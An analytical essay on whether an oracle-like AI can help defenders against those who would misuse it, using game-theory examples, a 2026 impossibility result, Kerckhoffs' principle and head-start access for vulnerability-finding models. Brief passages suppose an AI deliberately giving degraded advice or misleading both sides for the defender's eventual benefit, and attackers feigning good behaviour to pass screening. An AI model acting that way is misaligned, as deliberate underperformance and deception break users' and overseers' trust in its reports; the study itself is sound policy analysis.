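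Anthropic says the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. If all six keep the pledge, none falls behind the others by paying for audits, which removes one reason to break it. But the accord is voluntary, and the pledge doesn't by itself restrain a government that wants to misuse the companies' models.

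### How an oracle could help rivals agree

Controllers who distrust one another may find a charter drafted by an oracle easier to accept than one drafted by a rival. Each could question the oracle privately and ask whether the charter gives anyone a hidden advantage. A truthful oracle that knew of one would have to disclose it or decline to answer. They could also ask how each member of the group might break the charter, since each would want to know this about the other four.

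The oracle might also correct rivals' expectations of winning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five rivals can either share control, which is worth 30 to each, or fight for sole control, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the losers. If each believes he has a 40% chance of winning, he expects 40 from a fight and refuses to share. Their five chances add up to 200%, so they can't all be right. If the oracle convinces them that each has a 20% chance, each expects only 20 from a fight, and sharing is better for everyone.

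A truthful forecast can also wreck an agreement. If the oracle gives one rival a 70% chance of winning and the others 7.5% each, that rival expects a payoff of 70 from fighting and has no reason to accept 30 from sharing. He was willing to share only while he didn't know how strong he was. The group should therefore ask the oracle for the charter before asking it who is ahead.

A bargain may still suit everyone. Sharing is worth 150 in total, so the others could give the strongest rival 75 and keep 18.75 each, which is better for all of them than a fight. An oracle might be good at finding such bargains, but it can't make anyone honour them. Once the strongest rival has given up his advantage, the others may stop paying. He would need the payment in advance, or a guarantee from someone strong enough to enforce the bargain.

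### Controllers who never ask

All of this assumes that somebody asks the oracle to propose safeguards. A controller who is already ahead has little reason to ask, because a good charter would take power away from him. Asking could even hurt him, because if the oracle recommends outside inspection and he refuses, his colleagues will have a written record of the advice he rejected.

The controller may also ask only how to keep other people from misusing the oracle. Reeves wanted protection from the Pentagon, and many controllers would sincerely say that they, too, need protection from others. A correct answer to that question would still leave the controller free to use the oracle as he liked.

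Controllers who do ask may follow only the advice that requires little sacrifice. Vetting customers is a fairly small sacrifice for a company, and it also protects the company's reputation. Letting outsiders publish embarrassing findings is a larger one, and pausing while a rival catches up may be larger still. Anthropic has vetted customers since April. It opened its offices to METR in October after negotiations over publication, and it gave up its firm promise to pause. One company's choices are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the deterrence calculation.

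A legislature could require the owner of any sufficiently capable AI to let trustees or inspectors ask it how the owner might misuse it and what would prevent that. Outsiders would write the question, and the trustees or inspectors would read the whole answer. The owner could still ignore the advice but could not claim there had been none, and voters or courts could demand specific safeguards. The law would have to pass before the owner became strong enough to block it, and it would not cover an AI kept as secret as Reeves's adviser. The legislature would also have to decide how much of the answer to publish, because a list of ways to misuse such an AI could help people who had not yet thought of them.

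## A 2026 proof that public advice to defenders also helps attackers

An oracle that recommends a safeguard also reveals a weakness. If it advises a laboratory to put a second lock on its pathogen freezer, anyone who reads the advice learns that the freezer has only one. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) find in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that an AI cannot, in general, help a defender through public advice without also helping an attacker. The paper appeared on October 21, and nobody seems to have published a response yet.

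Mattsson and colleagues model a defender and an attacker who want opposite things and are both limited in what they can compute or what they know. An AI that is much less limited gives advice that both can read. If the AI could tell which of them would receive its advice, an ability the paper calls situational awareness, it could advise the defender privately. Their main result is that an AI without situational awareness can't give the defender the greatest possible help without also giving the attacker the greatest possible help.

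### The best guaranteed result

The main result concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose an auditor can check only one of two offices each day, and a clerk plans to misuse the oracle from one of them. Misuse does 3 units of damage at the first office and 1 at the second, but none if the auditor is checking that office. The clerk wants to do as much damage as he can.

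| Auditor's plan | Expected loss if he uses the first office | Expected loss if he uses the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check the second | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Flip a coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always check the first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check the first three days in four, at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last plan is the auditor's maximin strategy, which gives her the best result she can guarantee whatever the clerk does. If she checks the first office with probability p, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) there and p at the second. She minimizes the larger loss by making the two equal, at p = 3/4.

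Choosing at random lowers the guarantee from 1 to 0.75. The teaching notes *Mixed Strategies and Strictly vs. Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games* point out that such a guarantee holds only on average. On an unlucky day, the clerk uses the first office while the auditor is at the second, and the loss is 3.

The clerk has a maximin strategy too. If he uses the first office one day in four, the average loss is 0.75 whichever office she checks. So if both play well, neither can improve on 0.75.

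A game with two offices can be solved with a line of algebra, but one with thousands of options on each side takes far more work. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how much work they need. A problem is in P if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. DET is a smaller class inside P. It contains the problems that reduce to calculating determinants, which are numbers computed from square tables of numbers. Solving simultaneous linear equations is in DET, and many processors working in parallel can do it very fast.

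Finding a maximin strategy is among the hardest problems in P. Most researchers believe such problems lie outside DET, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, an AI able to solve everything in P can solve some games that a player limited to DET can't.

### Why the same advice works for both

The tradeoff is easiest to see in symmetric games, where both players have the same options and would swap payoffs if they swapped places. Suppose both players can solve only problems in DET, and the AI publishes advice about a game that is too hard for them.

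1. The defender combines the advice with the description of the game and calculates a maximin strategy.
2. The attacker has the same advice, the same description and the same computing power, so he can do the same calculation and get the same strategy.
3. Because the game is symmetric, that strategy guarantees him exactly what it guarantees the defender. It is therefore a maximin strategy for him too.

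The AI can't escape by writing the advice more cleverly, because step 2 works for any advice that the defender can use.

Real conflicts are rarely symmetric, but any zero-sum game can be turned into a symmetric one. Each player prepares a plan for defending and a plan for attacking. They then play the game twice, switching roles the second time, and add up the results. A maximin strategy for this double game contains a maximin strategy for each role. Symmetric games are therefore at least as hard to solve as zero-sum games in general, and an AI that enabled defenders to play every game perfectly would have to enable attackers to do so too.

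Useful advice often has this effect in lopsided games too. In a large game, the AI might publish only the short list of options that each player should sometimes use. The players can then usually find the right probabilities by solving linear equations, a problem in DET. The auditor, told to visit both offices, solves 3(1 − p) = p. The clerk, told to use both offices, solves 1 − q = 3q, where q is how often he should use the first office, and finds that q = 1/4.

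Some advice does help only defenders. If the oracle recommends unplugging a machine that nobody needs, an attacker gains nothing from reading the advice. So the argument rules out an AI that can always help defenders without also helping attackers, but a particular safeguard may still be safe to publish.

### Facts that only the AI knows

Players who can compute anything may still lack a fact that the AI has. Mattsson and colleagues illustrate this with a treasure hidden in one of two places, each equally likely. The defender and the attacker each search one place. If they choose different places, the one who finds the treasure gets 1 and the other gets nothing. If they choose the same place, each gets 1/2.

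Without advice, the defender and the attacker each get 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it and has to share it only when the attacker guesses right, which happens half the time. She therefore averages 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If the AI announces the location publicly, both go there and she gets 1/2 again. The treasure could be an unguarded copy of the AI that the defender wants to lock up and the attacker wants to steal, in which case telling everyone where it is would not improve the defender's chances.

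The AI can do better by announcing some facts and withholding others. In a second game, suppose a building has exactly one problem tonight, with four equally likely possibilities. One of two locks may be broken, in which case the defender wins if she repairs the right one. Otherwise, one of two guards is asleep, and the attacker wins if he picks that guard's gate. The defender scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

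| What the AI announces | Defender's average, lock broken | Defender's average, guard asleep | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only which lock is broken | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Under the last policy, the attacker can infer from silence that a guard is asleep but not which one, so he can only guess. The defender gains as much as she could from public advice, and the attacker gains nothing.

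This suggests that an oracle's charter should call for publishing the facts that only defenders can act on, such as which inspection needs more money, and withholding those that only a misuser can act on, such as which log nobody reads. But most facts about a safeguard help both sides. Even the unread log is an example, because inspectors need to know about it to start reading it. The best policy is also hard to compute. Mattsson and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi that the calculation is NP-hard even for a restricted class of security games, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

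### When a helpful AI makes the defender worse off

In a zero-sum game, access to private advice can't hurt the defender, because she can always ignore it. In other games it can hurt her, because the attacker may change his plans once he knows that an AI is advising her.

In one example from Mattsson and colleagues, the defender can either guess which of two equally likely situations she is in or decline to guess. The attacker chooses between two actions, L and R. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

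| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, she declines to guess, because even against R, guessing would give her an average of (4 − 10) ÷ 2 = −3. The attacker's best reply is R, and she gets 3.

Now an AI that knows the situation can privately tell her what it is. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess is better for her than declining, so he expects her to guess correctly and switches to L, which gives her 2. The AI's message was true, secret and useful, but she loses because the attacker knows she has an adviser and she can't convince him that she will ignore its advice. If he had not known about the adviser, she would have got 4.

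In the other example, the advice is public. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses how hard to hit her.

| Attacker's choice | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the attacker can't tell which she is, a major attack brings him 0.5 on average, a minor one 1.5, and no attack 1. So he makes a minor attack, and she gets 2.

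Suppose an AI can publish proof of whether the defender is strong or weak, and always does whatever is best for her at that moment. When she is strong, it publishes the proof, the attacker leaves her alone, and she gets 3. But when it publishes nothing, the attacker infers that she is weak and launches a major attack, and she gets −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to ½ × 3 + ½ × (−10) = −3.5.

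An oracle that certified good charters could also help attackers. If it certified every well-guarded laboratory that asked, thieves would target the laboratories without a certificate. The problem with guardrails that refuse only dangerous questions is a special case of this.

In both games, the AI could restore the original result by committing in advance to reveal nothing, but it would also give up the cases where speaking would have helped, such as the one where the strong defender gets 3. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) studies how much players can gain by committing themselves before others move. But the other side has to see the commitment and believe it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games with perfectly rational players, the benefit disappears if observing the first player's move reduces the other side's payoff even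 slightly. The benefit returns when players are less than perfectly rational. To check whether an oracle is really committed to silence, an outsider has to inspect software that its controllers can change, which takes considerable effort.

### A safeguard that the misuser reads first

These results apply to Bostrom's suggestion because a proposed safeguard is advice to a defender. If the danger is an outside thief, the oracle can give its advice to the controllers alone. But if the controllers are likely to misuse the oracle, private advice reaches the attackers and not the people who need protection.

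Situational awareness does not solve this, because the same person may be both defender and attacker. A minister may sincerely ask how a colleague could misuse the oracle, then use its list of misuses herself two years later. The oracle could identify her correctly when she asked and still be unable to predict whether she would become an attacker.

A safeguard can still work when misusers can read it. Mattsson and colleagues do not discuss this point, but it follows from the definition of a maximin strategy. Suppose the auditor posts a notice saying that she checks the first office three days in four, at random. Whichever office the clerk chooses after reading it, the average loss is still 0.75, because she chose her plan assuming that he would respond in the most damaging way.

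Whether publishing the plan helps her depends on what she and the clerk would have done without it. Suppose she had been flipping a coin. A clever clerk would have used the first office every time, so publishing the better plan cuts her average loss from 1.5 to 0.75. If the clerk knew nothing about the offices and always used the second, her average loss would have been only 0.5, and publishing the plan raises it to 0.75. Public advice therefore does the most harm where attackers are ignorant. An oracle's controllers are unlikely to be ignorant, because they can ask the oracle how to get round its safeguards, so publishing a sound safeguard against them tells them fairly little.

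Kerckhoffs reached a similar view about military ciphers in his 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*. The second of his six requirements for an army's cipher was that the system should not need to be secret and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He used "system" to mean the tables, dictionaries and machines, not the key, which the users should be able to change. He argued that if many people carry a system that depends on secrecy, any battle in which one of them takes part may expose it, even if no clerk commits treason. He also recalled how a Spaniard stole the cipher of Napoleon's marshal Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns.

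*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the general rule that any secret in a security system is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system."

The auditor's plan meets this standard. The rule on the door corresponds to the published cipher, and her random choice each morning corresponds to the key. She must still keep that choice secret, because if the clerk learns each day where she is going, he uses the other office, and the average loss rises to ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. If she can't keep it secret, she would do better to check the first office every day and accept a loss of 1.

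*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the same principle to hospitals whose staff might look at patients' records without a good reason. They say that an audit, like a cipher, should work even if everyone knows how it works. In their model, the auditor sets a fine and publishes the probability of inspecting each target, but can inspect only one. The fine has a drawback, because fear of punishment makes a workplace less productive.

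A fine can deter the clerk from any misuse, even if he knows the exact odds of being caught. Suppose he gains whatever the misuse costs and pays 2 if she catches him, and she checks the first office five days in eight and the second on the other three. He then does better by staying honest, because his expected gain from misuse is 3 × 3/8 − 2 × 5/8 = −0.125 at the first office and 1 × 5/8 − 2 × 3/8 = −0.125 at the second.

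A defender may lose surprisingly little by publishing her plan, even when she could keep it secret. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) considers a defender who is unsure whether attackers have been watching her. If a patrol that can cover several places can also cover just some of them, her best published strategy is also an equilibrium strategy when attackers see nothing, so she can use it whether or not they are watching. But real attackers don't always behave as this model assumes. The same paper describes earlier experiments in which people playing attackers saw only a few of the defender's moves. A strategy that allowed for their biases did better than the others tested.

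Some safeguards depend on surprise. A hidden camera or a false document planted to catch a thief loses most of its value when the thief reads about it, so an oracle should not recommend one in public. A guaranteed result may also be bad. If misuse causes a loss of 3,000 at the first office and 1,000 at the second, the same plan guarantees an average loss no higher than 750, which may be far more than anyone will accept. That is the best the auditor can guarantee with one inspection a day, so she may need to hire a second auditor.

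### Ways to help only the defender

The simplest way to give an AI situational awareness is to screen its users. AI companies already do this when they offer their newest models to approved organisations first. Mattsson and colleagues warn that an attacker may invent a suitable history or behave well for several rounds to obtain valuable advice later. He will do so whenever he expects the advice to be worth the effort. Screening therefore works best against people who want something of modest value, but someone seeking a pathogen recipe or a plan for a coup may be willing to behave well for years. Close screening also takes some privacy from honest users, because the AI needs to know more about them.

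The AI could also ask questions that a defender can answer more easily than an attacker. If a person says he wants to deal with an unwelcome approach, the AI could ask what has already happened and how it felt. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that the AI might even measure how long he takes to reply. But some victims find it hard to describe what happened to them, and a practised swindler may answer at once. Attackers can also tell each other which answers work.

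Encryption is more reliable if the AI knows who the defender is. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. The AI could therefore publish advice that everyone can download but only the defender can read. The difficulty is deciding whose key to use. If the danger comes from the controllers, the key should belong to somebody else, such as a court or an independent inspector. The controllers could still read the advice before the AI encrypts it, unless someone else controls the encryption step.

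A head start gives defenders the advice first and everyone else the same advice later. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled such a head start for AI that finds software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for people to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to learn where the flaw was.

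The model gives each step a weekly chance of success. In the model, a defender using Claude Mythos Preview takes about 10 weeks on average to send out a patch. An attacker needs about 7 weeks to get ready with Mythos Preview, but nearly 12 with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, so giving both sides access at once helps the defender very little. When both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's score rose only from −13.79 to −13.22, where zero would mean no losses. Keeping the attacker one model behind raised it to −9.47.

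The best head start in Landolt and colleagues' analysis was 24 weeks, during which everyone else has to wait for the new AI model. They chose the penalty for waiting themselves. GPT-5.1, playing five imaginary security experts, estimated the chances of success from published tests. A head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials that varied those estimates. The finding that a head start is best seems more trustworthy than the exact number of weeks.

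Giving defenders a head start works well when they can repair the weakness permanently. Once the laboratory has fitted its second lock, it no longer matters much who reads the advice. For a charter that restrains controllers, the trustees and inspectors need the head start. They could receive the oracle's answer a few weeks before the controllers do and use the time to copy records and secure their own access.

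The AI could also give everyone worse advice. Mattsson and colleagues suggest answers that get the reader only within a certain distance of the best strategy, or that include randomness so that anyone who follows them naively does badly. This limits attackers but also hurts the defender. If the auditor's advice is off by ten percentage points and she checks the first office 65% of the time instead of 75%, a clever clerk can cause an average loss of 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 instead of 0.75. Companies also have little reason to sell an AI that deliberately underperforms, and users might reasonably see this as manipulation.

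### How far the model applies to an oracle

Most of these games are played only once, but an oracle's controllers would ask it questions for years. Repeated questioning could help the oracle, since it might learn from earlier conversations who is likely to misuse its advice. Mattsson and colleagues note that even knowing how many of its users are attackers would give it some situational awareness. Repeated questioning could also help an attacker who asks more often than defenders do. Over a long period, an AI that favoured the defender might even mislead both sides if it expected the defender to benefit in the end, but a truthful oracle could not do this.

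The difference between P and DET is a fairly modest obstacle in practice. An ordinary computer can solve very large zero-sum games given some time, so an attacker who is not in a hurry may not need the AI's calculations. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that computational limits may not be the right measure of the tradeoff. The information games are probably a better guide to disputes over an oracle, because the clerk can do the arithmetic but may not know which log nobody reads.

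In the model, both players also have the same abilities and initial beliefs. If the defender had much more computing power, some advice might help only the defender, because the attacker could not finish the calculation in time. That would be a reason to limit attackers' access to computing power, but such limits would not restrain a government, which already has powerful computers.

The model's AI has no practical limits on what it can compute or know, while any real system will make mistakes. Scientist AI, for example, would only estimate how likely an outcome is. Errors matter for published safeguards because a maximin strategy protects the defender only in the game she actually faces. Suppose the oracle mixes up the two offices, and misuse really causes a loss of 1 at the first and 3 at the second. The auditor follows its advice and checks the first office three days in four. Because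 the plan is public, the clerk knows this. If he also knows the true losses, he uses the second office and causes an average loss of ¾ × 3 = 2.25. Had the auditor chosen an office by flipping a coin, the average loss would have been at most 1.5.

The payoffs are even harder to know when the players' interests only partly conflict. Five controllers may all want to prevent a theft while each hopes to gain an advantage over the other four. Advice can then backfire even if it is true and private, as in the two games where a helpful AI does harm. To predict whether it will, the oracle would need to know what each controller wants and what each expects the others to do.

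A defender may also become an attacker. Mattsson and colleagues ask what an AI should do if its advice gives an apparent defender enough information to sabotage the attacker. For example, a security service that asks how to stop a coup might learn enough to arrest every rival of the government, including those who were planning nothing. The oracle would have helped the defender as intended, but the people it had classed as attackers would then need protection from that defender.
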